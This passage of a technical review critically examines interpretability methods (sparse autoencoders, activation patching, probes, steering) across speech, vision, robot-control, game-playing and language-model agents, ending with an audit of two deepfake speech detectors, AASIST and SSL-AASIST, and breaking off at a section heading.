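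Yıldırım claims only that competitive forecasting doesn't require superposition, and accepts that looking at attention or the residual stream, or training the SAE differently, might reveal more. The feed-forward block is the widest part of the model, where Yıldırım expects the pressure towards superposition to be weakest, so finding no superposition there is weak evidence about the residual stream, which is half as wide. Two other 2026 studies that Yıldırım cites found interpretable SAE features in Chronos models, which are large forecasters pretrained on many series. The result may well hold for small models on these benchmarks but not for time series in general.

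### Features in two speech models

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two speech models, HuBERT and Whisper. HuBERT learned to predict labels for hidden stretches of speech, and Whisper learned mainly to transcribe speech. Each SAE had 6,144 dictionary entries, eight times the width of the models' activations, and kept an average of 50 active per 20-millisecond frame.

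They also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but left it out because its code was "not sufficiently sparse". They found that the number of entries that ever became active was about the same as the number of dimensions. This is more relevant to the third assumption than to the second, because their SAE fixes the average number of active entries in advance. The detailed results cover only models that had passed this check, so the omission also matters when judging how widely SAEs work on audio.

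To compare two dictionaries, Aparin and colleagues applied the Jaccard index to the frames on which two features are active:

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{frames where both are active}}{\text{frames where at least one is active}}.$$

A feature counts as matched if its $\chi$ with some feature in the other dictionary is above 0.5. Unrelated features rarely match by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a share $p$ of frames, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which reaches 0.5 only when each is active on two thirds of frames, and a typical feature here is active on less than 1%.

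The table gives the number of matched features out of 6,144. The first three columns of results compare two SAEs trained on the same HuBERT layer from different random seeds.

| Layer | Seeds, speech | Seeds, everyday sounds | Seeds, music | HuBERT and Whisper, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) | 50 (1%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) | 95 (2%) |
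| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) | 65 (1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) | 125 (2%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) | 180 (3%) |

The abstract gives the agreement between seeds as "over 50%". Agreement is that high at layers 10 and 12 on speech and at layer 10 on music, but at no layer on everyday sounds, and at layer 1 it is about 7% at best. These percentages understate the agreement among active features, because entries that never become active can't match anything. Correcting for this would still leave the early layers well below 50%. Aparin and colleagues report that at least 1,536 entries were active, twice the model's dimension, so even the highest count at layer 1, 419 matches, would be at most 27% of the active entries.

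HuBERT and Whisper share far fewer features than two seeds of HuBERT do (180 versus 3,164 at layer 12). Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training, which is plausible, but the measure could also miss some agreement. Suppose a HuBERT feature is active for the four frames of a vowel. If Whisper's version starts one frame late, both are active on three of the five frames where either is active, and they match with an overlap of 0.6. If it starts two frames late, the overlap is two frames out of six, and they don't match. Splitting has a similar effect. If two Whisper features each cover half of a HuBERT feature, each has an overlap of exactly 0.5 with it, just short of a match. Allowing small shifts in time and matching groups of features would show how much of the gap these effects explain. Aparin and colleagues also don't report agreement between seeds for Whisper,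 so Whisper's ceiling is unknown.

Aparin and colleagues then tried to erase concepts. Removing the 1,152 features most useful for recognising the spoken letter "A", or 19% of the dictionary, almost erased it. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the dictionary was removed. The abstract gives "19-27%" as the range for erasing a concept, but 27% is the threshold for damaging the other vowels. Erasing a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features.

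They contrast this with text, where removing tens of features can erase notions such as gender or occupation, and conclude that speech is more redundant and more distributed. The comparison changes the concept, the model and the editing procedure together, so it doesn't isolate the modality. In the accent test, they also trained a new classifier after each removal, which could pick up any cue that was left. And an edited reconstruction loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, which may be more in one domain than in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the edit to the original activation,

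$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ is the original code and $z'$ is the edited one. This keeps the reconstruction error out of the comparison.

### Reconstruction scores and untrained networks

Reconstruction error and the number of active entries can be computed for any activation. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call these structural metrics in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and say that they transfer naturally from language to vision. The calculation carries over to a new domain, but equal scores in two domains are not necessarily equally good. For example, at 50 audio frames a second, fifty active entries per frame is 2,500 a second, while fifty per text token may cover a whole word. Better reconstruction also does not always preserve more of the model's behaviour. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues,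 2026) compared several dictionaries on the language model Qwen3. One explained 76% of the variance in the model's activations and recovered 92.5% of the predictive performance lost when the activations were replaced by their average. Another explained only 68% of the variance but recovered 94.2% of the performance.

Scoring whether a feature means anything is harder. With text, researchers usually ask a language model to describe each feature from passages that activate it, then test the description on other passages. Heap and colleagues applied this to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies whose weights they had randomised. They gave a Llama model passages with some tokens marked and asked it whether the marks fitted the description. At the largest size, features from the trained and randomised models scored about equally well. When they instead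 gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

This can happen when the input is already a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$. A random weight matrix $W$ then gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the feature directions but keeps the sparse code $z$, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs more sparse, but they leave open which effect matters more.

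In later layers, features from the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a good average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything learned, not that they find nothing learned. They studied one family of models, and the gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the small ones. An earlier study of chess models that they cite found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

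An untrained network's score therefore depends partly on how much sparse structure the input already has. If that baseline is high for text and low for chess, equal scores for the trained models would mean that they had learned different amounts of structure. Their measure of variety can't be applied directly to sound because it relies on recurring tokens, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do.

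### Testing whether image features mean anything

Klotz and colleagues adapted the test of meaning to vision, using photographs that people had already labelled. They treated each feature as on or off for each photograph and used the F1 score to measure how well it matched each label. Because an SAE often splits a concept across several features, they allowed up to three features to represent it together.

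Suppose 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature is active on 12 of these and on 3 unstriped birds, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. A second is active on 6 of the remaining striped birds and on a fourth unstriped bird, which gives a score of 0.44. If we classify a bird as striped when either feature is active, we correctly identify 18 of the 20 with 4 false positives, and the score rises to 0.86. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

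A feature could still match "striped belly" because striped birds tend to sit on reeds. To test for this, they used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one kind of object from a scene, and checked the edits by hand. Their TAPAScore is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where the first term is the average change in whether the features for the added attribute are on, and the second is the same for the removed one. Even this score changes scale between their two datasets. In the bird images an edit adds one attribute and removes another, so the maximum is 2. In the scenes it only removes, the first term is set to zero, and the maximum is 1.

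When Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one, the matching score fell sharply and TAPAScore fell nearly to zero. An existing measure of the similarity among a feature's images barely changed. Another, which measures how well the SAE preserves which images are near each other, was higher for the untrained SAE. These results are a good reason to prefer the new scores, but they don't address Heap and colleagues' concern, because the image model was trained throughout. Addressing it would require testing a trained SAE on an untrained image model.

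The edits also changed which dictionaries looked best. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped steeply. So using the same dictionary size for a text model and an image model won't necessarily give equally meaningful features.

This approach depends on labels, so a feature gets no credit for detecting something nobody annotated. Most sensor data has few labels. The edits may be easier for sound than for pictures, since a researcher can mix a bark into a recording without changing anything else.

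### Captions as judges

Where labels are missing, researchers use automatic captions, which give the language model judging a feature less information than it has for text, where it reads the tokens that activate the feature. For sound, Aparin and colleagues joined the frames on which a feature was active, cut them into two-second clips, captioned the clips with a captioning model, and had a language model merge the captions. This method found features for ringing alarms and birdsong. But the captioning model was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds, and it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Joining frames from different moments may also remove the context that made them recognisable.

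A poor caption can therefore reflect the captioner's vocabulary, so comparing caption scores for music and speech features would be biased against speech. Testing the captioner on clips of known syllables would reveal this problem. Aparin and colleagues have separate evidence that the features carry phonetic information. They labelled features by phoneme, and the labels identified the phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. But a frame counted as correct if any of its active features had the right label, and dozens are active at once, so these figures are hard to interpret without a chance baseline.

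Some visual features may have no good caption. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, trained one SAE on the image and text vectors of CLIP. Among the features that responded mainly to images, one activated on repeating patterns of many shapes and colours, and another on objects that were partly ocean blue. The captions that activated each feature had little in common.

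Yan and colleagues avoid captions by using a separate image or text model to measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. They report two versions of the score. The first is how much more similar these inputs are than random inputs, relative to the similarity among random inputs. The second is how often they are more similar.

| Score for the SAE's features | Images | Text |
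|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in similarity | 0.120 | 0.244 |
| Share of comparisons won | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The features are more consistent on text by the first score and on images by the second. The first score is divided by the random similarity, which inflates it when that similarity is close to zero, and this may happen more with one judging model than the other. The second score was meant to fix that problem, but it still uses a different judge for each modality, so neither score can show whether the SAE explains text or images better.

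### Text features in a model that sees pictures

A more direct test of transfer is to reuse a dictionary without retraining it. In a work-in-progress post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the text model Gemma-2B to a version of LLaVA built on that model. They gave it photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset and looked up the existing text-based descriptions of the features that activated.

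At layer 10, a feature described as terms for underwater animals and marine research was among the top features for 88 of 100 dolphin photographs. In the first layer, the leading feature for the dolphin photographs was about cooking recipes and server deployment. For photographs of clouds, one of the two leading features at layer 12 was described as "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure" and appeared for 89 of 100 photographs.

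The cloud feature shows how a feature can transfer to a new domain even when its description doesn't. It may respond to anything the model connects with the word "cloud", and the describer happened to see passages about computing. The dictionary entry exists in both domains, but nobody has shown that it measures the same thing in both, as measurement invariance requires.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the features. They report an F1 score of 0.83, close to the 0.85 of LLaVA's own image encoder and far above the 0.48 of a linear probe on the token that marks the end of the image. But the classifier pooled features from 576 image tokens and the probe used only one, so pooling alone could explain the gap between them. A fair baseline would be a probe on the same 576 tokens without the SAE. Even with that baseline, the experiment couldn't establish whether image and text models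 develop the same features on their own, because LLaVA learned to translate images into a form its language model can use.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of the world, whatever the architecture or modality. If this is right, an interpretability method should find the same features in a text model and an image model, and failing to find them would cast doubt on the method.

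The main evidence came from pairs of images and captions. For each pair, one finds the $k$ nearest images according to an image model and the $k$ nearest captions according to a language model, then counts how many belong to the same pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with $k = 10$. The models shared 13.5% of their neighbours on average when there were 1,024 pairs to choose from, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million.

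The larger collection makes the test harder. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so almost any other car can count as a neighbour of a pictured car. Among millions of pictures, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow with the collection, agreement stayed stable. Two models of the same modality also kept agreeing on close neighbours in large collections, which makes it unlikely that the metric simply breaks down at scale. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not fine structure. They also found that agreement, which had been reported to rise with language-model strength, levels off for recent models.

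Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more favourable to it. They first correct for chance, because wide models look similar when there are few examples and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. They shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, repeat the full analysis each time, including the layer search, and use the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold. They then rescale each score as Cho and colleagues rescaled circuit overlap, with this threshold in place of the chance overlap, and set negative results to zero. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

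Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures that compare all the distances at once. For linear CKA, one such measure, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global structure.

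The two sets of results are compatible. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, and Koepke and colleagues argue that this setup tests coarse categories. Together, the results support looking for counterparts to a feature such as "car" across modalities, but give little reason to expect one for every feature about pose or make.

### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

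Researchers can train one dictionary over several models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for vision models. Each training step encodes one randomly chosen model's activation and reconstructs every model's activation from that code. SPARC, a related method, adds up the models' codes and selects one set of active entries for all of them. In both methods, each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the dictionary is a shared numbering of entries.

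A shared selection can itself create the agreement that the method finds between models. Entry 7, for example, is selected for every model on exactly the same inputs, even if selecting separately for each model would have given different results. Because each decoder has its own direction for entry 7, the entry could represent a dog in one model and its lead in another, if the two usually appear together. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that such methods align concepts only by their index and leave each model with its own version.

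Ognev and colleagues tested how well features agree across models when each model selects its own dictionary entries. Their dictionary, SharedSAE, covers four language models with about a billion parameters each. For half of training, the models select entries jointly, and for the other half, one random model selects them for all four. Feature strengths were more strongly correlated across models in SPARC than in SharedSAE under joint selection, but less strongly when each model selected its own entries. That change also lowered SPARC's explained variance from 0.73 to 0.61 on average, and from 0.63 to 0.25 on Gemma-3, while SharedSAE's stayed at 0.80. Some of SPARC's apparent agreement had therefore come from joint selection.

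When each encoder selected features without the other models, SharedSAE's features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features from separate SAEs matched afterwards. This is good evidence that the four models can use a common code, and better evidence than joint selection could give, but it is weaker evidence that they already had one. Training rewarded each encoder for producing a code from which the other models' activations could be reconstructed, which pushed the codes towards agreement. Separate SAEs tend to understate agreement, because two dictionaries for the same model can differ between seeds, as HuBERT's did. The true agreement may lie anywhere between the two measurements.

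A shared dictionary may also leave out what is specific to one model. SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explain, but when its reconstructions replaced the activations, the models' predictions diverged from the originals by 0.330 on average, compared with 0.274 for separate SAEs. Some of the lost information evidently affected the predictions, and it could include features that only one model has.

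All four models read text, so the result isn't direct evidence about images or sound. To test images, a researcher could train the same kind of dictionary on a text model and an image model, once with the captions shuffled and once with an untrained copy of one model in place of the trained one. The shuffled run would measure how much agreement the training procedure creates by itself. The run with the untrained copy would also include agreement that comes from structure already in the inputs. Judging by Heap and colleagues' results, that could be a large share for text.

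## When the model acts: robots, games and language-model agents

A robot's movements change what its cameras record next, whereas a captioning model's output doesn't change the photograph it describes. The effect of patching the robot's model therefore depends on where the researcher measures it.

The researcher can compare the model's next action with and without the patch. They can also play the model a recorded episode and compare its actions at every step, although its actions don't change what happens in the recording. Or they can let the patched model control the robot and see whether it completes the task.

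In an invented example, a gripper starts 16 cm from a cup. At each step the model moves it half the remaining distance, and the episode succeeds if the gripper is within 1.5 cm of the cup after six steps. Without a patch, the gripper ends 0.25 cm short.

| Effect of the patch | Change in first action | Total change on the recording | Live episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm too little, first step only | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0.4 cm short, succeeds |
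| 1 cm too far at every step | 1 cm | 6 cm | 1.7 cm past, fails |
| 2 cm too little, then 2 cm too far, alternating | 2 cm | 12 cm | 1.1 cm past, succeeds |

Each score ranks a different patch highest. In the live episode, the model halves any error at the next step, so a single error fades, but a new 1 cm error at every step builds up towards 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 cm. The recording can't show this because the model's errors don't affect its later inputs.

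The timing of an intervention matters too. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, removed dictionary features from the robot model GR00T N1.5 during part of each simulated episode. Success fell from 100% to 70.3% when they did this early, and to about 86% when they did it in the middle or late. Removing the features throughout the episode gave 69.5%, hardly worse than removing them only early on.

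### Scoring a movement

A logit difference needs a right answer and a wrong one. But a motor command is a list of numbers, such as how far to move and turn the hand, and many slightly different commands would work equally well. Some robot models do output tokens. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. But neighbouring bins mean almost the same movement, so calling one of them the wrong answer is arbitrary.

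| Substitute | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Squared error against a demonstration | The demonstrated movement is the only right one |
| Cosine similarity of action vectors | Direction matters and size doesn't, and distances, angles and gripper settings share a scale |
| A physical quantity, such as hand height | The researcher knows which quantity the component should affect |
| Distance between whole paths | The paths have similar lengths |
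| Success rate | The pass mark captures the effect, and success isn't already near 0% or 100% |

The choice of measure can decide the result. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them into the same model while it attempted another task. They then measured how often its movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one. For GR00T N1.5, this override rate was 57.0% when they compared action vectors and 6.7% when they compared the hand's velocity. For another model, X-VLA, the rate was 99.8% when they excluded near-ties, which made up 60% of the steps, and 39.5% when they included them.

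On long tasks in a third model, π0.5, the override rate was 95.8% by cosine similarity, but only 45.8% of the paths were closer in shape to the recorded task. Grant and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in path length and trust the cosine result. But in a separate test, the rate by cosine similarity was still 87.0% when they shuffled the order of the recorded steps, so a high override rate doesn't show that the robot carried out the recorded task.

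### Language in two robot models

Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi asked how much two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, rely on the instruction. They sampled 10,000 moments from 378 recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, so neither model controlled a robot during the study.

Both models learn by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$,

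$$x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1,$$

and the model learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the action. The metric is the squared error of that prediction.

They corrupted the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object absent from the scene, and an empty string. They patched the residual stream after the attention step in each layer of the action module. Most results are gradient estimates of the patching effect, which they checked by patching selected layers directly.

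Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was almost the same as that of using a synonym. π0.5 was more sensitive to changed verbs and GR00T to changed nouns.

Wulff and Cangelosi also conclude from the size of the estimates that GR00T is more sensitive to language overall. That comparison is unreliable because the estimates correlated with the real patching effects at 0.946 in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, where they were usually too small. The metric also isn't a fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so its units may differ between the models. The apparent difference in sensitivity could therefore come largely from the method of measurement.

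The signs of the scores are also hard to interpret. A helpful patch should score below zero, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative values in the last layers as surprising and suggest that later layers compensate for the corruption.

Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the models understand the instruction. If "left" becomes "right", a model that understands the change should move away from the original demonstration, and its error should rise. But the error would also rise if the new wording merely confused the model. Wulff and Cangelosi say their results establish influence, not correct interpretation, and suggest live episodes as a next step.

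### Replaying a task and restoring a goal

Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 live episodes, nearly all in simulation. Their best-known result is a 99.6% override rate for π0.5 across 1,968 episodes. They repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm. With the patch, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never performed the recorded task without the patch. When they moved the object 10–15 cm, the patched arm still went to the old location in all 50 trials. They conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

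The patch can't support that conclusion. It replaces every action position in layers 16 and 17 of the action module, and layer 17 is the last, so nothing the model computes from the new scene can reach the output. The paper's own check confirms that the patched model outputs exactly the recorded action when given the same starting noise. The arm would therefore return to the old location even if π0.5 normally tracked objects perfectly. Without the patch, it did reach for the moved object. A random vector at the same site produced neither task reliably, but we would also expect that from replacing the final layer with noise.

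Separate evidence that π0.5 is brittle comes from a benchmark cited by Grant and colleagues, in which moving the objects reduced its success from 92–98% to 8–38%. The benchmark measures behaviour, so it doesn't show what the activations represent.

Another of their experiments is more informative because the later layers can still respond to the scene. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single direction to the instruction positions in layer 2 of π0.5's vision-language part. They computed the direction from episodes with the true instruction.

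| Condition, in simulation | Successful episodes out of 150 |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 |
| Filler plus a random direction of equal size | 6 |

If we use successes instead of logit differences, the restored fraction is (113 − 12)/(139 − 12) = 0.80. The control with another task's direction rules out a general boost to performance. Grant and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show whether the direction could override a competing instruction.

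### Steering and dictionary features

Earlier steering work used individual neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified the words most strongly promoted by the vector that each feed-forward neuron adds to the residual stream. They then fixed the activations of groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" while the model ran.

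In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA move the hand 27.7% further on average than the "slow" ones. All ten comparisons had p-values below 0.001, although the smallest effect was 0.09 standard deviations. An effect that small would normally need over 1,000 pairs to reach that p-value, but each setting had 100 episodes. The test therefore probably counted individual steps as samples, and steps within an episode aren't independent.

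Häon and colleagues also used a physical UR5 arm with another model, π0-FAST. In one task, the steered model controlled the arm for ten episodes per condition. Steering the "low" neurons reduced the arm's maximum height, while steering the "high" ones made little difference. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unsteered actions, and the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each step. The speed results therefore don't show how the arm would move under steering.

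Closed-loop tests also expose a weakness in the usual scores for SAEs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' activations with SAE reconstructions and let the models act in simulation.

| Part of the model | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
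| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action module, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can push OpenVLA's output into a different bin. The robot then often stops moving, so its camera image stays the same and nothing prompts it to start again. Grant and colleagues found the same failure in OpenVLA, but a version that outputs continuous numbers kept an average success rate of 80.1% with reconstructed activations. This supports the explanation, although the two versions also differ in their training. Only 3.1% of the dictionary entries at OpenVLA's layer 16 were ever active, which may also contribute to the failure. A few large directions may account for most of the variance while smaller ones carry information the robot needs.

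The best SAE settings also differ between models. In π0.5, success was 81.3% when Grant and colleagues encoded the activations at each action position separately, but only 3.3% when they averaged them over all positions before encoding. In X-VLA, averaging worked better, with 80.4% success compared with 50.6% for separate encoding. A researcher who chose the setting on one model and reused it on the other would underestimate the second model's dictionary.

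Jin and colleagues then scaled individual features up or down. In OpenVLA, features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, had the strongest effects. In π0.5, single-feature edits barely affected the vision-language part, while the action module failed under edits to almost any features selected by score. They also ran a study on a real robot, and report that edits can change the motion without changing the success rate. Scaling leaves an inactive feature at zero, whereas *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fixes features at a large value, so effect sizes from the two procedures aren't directly comparable.

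*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses SAEs to compare vision-language-action models with world-action models, which also form internal predictions of future images. It compares activations that play the same role in each model, such as those for the current image or the coming action. It then sorts the features, partly by how often and how long they are active, using a classifier trained on hand-checked examples. Using one classifier for every model itself assumes invariance, because the same pattern of activity has to mean the same thing in each.

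### Planned moves in Sokoban

Games make some of this easier, because the moves are discrete and researchers can design a level for each test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board, so researchers know where to probe.

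For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board, but the raw board is a fairly weak baseline because a linear probe can't work out a route. An untrained network would be a stricter baseline.

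Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps while it kept computing. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent both took the long route and solved the level.

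| Layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were of similar size, but their success varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets. The size of the probe directions' advantage is therefore uncertain, though they did better on average in every comparison. This is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes detect. It is harder to establish whether the agent forms a new plan, because a probe will detect its own direction on the squares where the researchers added it. Changes on other squares are more convincing, and Bush and colleagues show examples.

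### Language-model agents over long runs

A language-model agent also works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search or a software test, and a program runs it and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. Zhang and Nanda, Quirke, and Kadu and colleagues all scored patches by their effect on the answer to a single prompt. Their results therefore don't show how well patching works over hundreds of steps, and neither does success with robots or Sokoban.

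One difficulty is matching positions between the patched and unpatched runs. If a patch makes a coding agent run its tests before editing a file, the two prompts contain different text after that, so token 5,000 in one has no counterpart in the other. The researcher can instead match positions by role, such as the last token before each command. Replaying recorded tool results works only until the agent issues a different command, because the next recorded result is the output of the original command.

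A patch at step 5 can affect step 50 through the text the agent wrote in between, or through stored state, since transformers usually store results from earlier tokens and reuse them. To separate the two, the researcher can delete the stored state and recompute it from the text without the patch. Any effect that remains must come from the text or from changes to the agent's environment, such as edited files.

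Probes may be less accurate on agent runs, because tool results can look unlike the text the probes were trained on. Even if accuracy doesn't drop, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per step will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of harmless 200-step runs, if the errors are independent ($1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87$). A threshold that works for single answers may therefore be useless for long runs.

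Outcomes also vary from run to run, so a researcher needs about 385 independent runs with the patch and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 60% to 50%. Starting both versions from a saved copy of the same run, just before the patch, removes the variation from earlier steps and can reduce the number of runs needed.

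## A complete audit of two audio models

Most of the studies so far apply one or two methods to a few models. In *Watching the Wrong Thing*, Gavin_Lee (2026) used probes, patching and several other tools to investigate nine questions about two detectors of fake speech, AASIST and SSL-AASIST. Each detector takes about four seconds of audio and decides whether it is real human speech or a synthetic or altered voice. The findings on only three of the nine questions clearly held for both detectors, even though the two share most of their design and their labelled training data.

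### Two detectors with similar back ends

Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, describe the smaller model, which works in four steps:

1. A front end of 70 filters splits the sound by frequency, and a convolutional network turns the result into a map with frequency on one axis and time on the other.
2. The model summarises this map in two sets of vectors, called nodes. A spectral node holds the largest values in one frequency band over the whole clip. A temporal node holds the largest values at one moment over all the bands.
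3. Each set passes through its own attention layer. These are the spectral and temporal branches. Later layers mix the two sets and collect information from both in an extra vector, the stack node.
4. The final layer reads five blocks of 32 numbers: the maximum and average of the temporal nodes, the maximum and average of the spectral nodes, and the stack node. It turns these 160 numbers into one logit for "real" and one for "fake".

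Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) built SSL-AASIST in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*. They replaced the filters with wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, a large speech model pretrained on 128 languages, and then trained the front and back ends together.

| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Frequency filters | wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R |
| Parameters | 297,866 | 317,837,834 |
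| Spectral nodes | 23 frequency bands | 42 groups of learned dimensions |
| Noise added to the training audio | None | RawBoost |
| How the map becomes nodes | Largest values | Attention-weighted sums |
| Temporal nodes kept after the branch | 70% | 50% |

Gavin_Lee points out the difference in training noise and so doesn't attribute every later difference to the front end. The differences in the last two rows, which come from the original papers, are further reasons for caution because they affect the two branches directly, so the back ends are similar but not identical.

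### The nine questions

| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence predict errors on familiar data? | Yes | Yes | Transfers |
| Does some direction in the activations control the answer? | Yes | Yes | Transfers |
| Does evidence of the true class survive inside after an attack? | On familiar data | On familiar data | Transfers |
| Is real speech easy to attack? | Yes | On new data only | Conditional |
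| Which branch carries the answer? | Both equally | Temporal | Inverts |
| Which blocks does the final layer rely on? | Averages and stack node | Maxima | Inverts |
| Why does the model fail on new data? | Lost information | Misplaced threshold | Inverts |
| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single band | No frequency axis | Can't be asked |
| Can an attacker avoid the site that matters? | Can be tested | Nothing to avoid | Can't be asked |

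Three of the questions concern deliberate attacks on the detectors. The other six, including all three inversions, use ordinary recordings.

Gavin_Lee warns that three out of nine isn't an estimate of how often findings transfer, because there are only two models and one person chose the questions. The count also depends on how the questions are worded. For example, the question about a controlling direction counts as a transfer because both models have such a direction somewhere, but SSL-AASIST has none in its spectral branch, where AASIST does. The confidence result rests on little data for SSL-AASIST, which made only seven errors on familiar data. The main AASIST results cover three training seeds, but several of the causal results for SSL-AASIST come from one.

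We can't tell from the outcomes whether the instrument changed or the models differ. The interpretation by invariance level that follows is ours, not Gavin_Lee's.

### An axis that exists in one model

Each of AASIST's 23 spectral nodes corresponds to a known range of frequencies, so a researcher can patch one band at a time. No single band provides much of the evidence by itself. The largest effect from patching one band was 0.038, compared with 0.60–0.72 for patching the whole set.

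SSL-AASIST also has nodes called spectral, but they don't correspond to frequency bands. For each 20-millisecond step, wav2vec 2.0 produces 1,024 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 128. The back end treats these as 128 frequency bands and keeps the largest of every three neighbours, which leaves 42 nodes. Nothing in this procedure makes node 10 represent a higher frequency than node 9, so the result of patching node 10 couldn't be attributed to any frequency.

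This is a configural failure, because the second model has no unit that corresponds to a frequency band. Adjusting the scores can't fix it. A researcher could instead filter the same band out of the recordings for both models and compare how much their answers change. That comparison has a common unit, but it tests which frequencies in the sound matter, not where the models represent the evidence.

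### Patching the two branches

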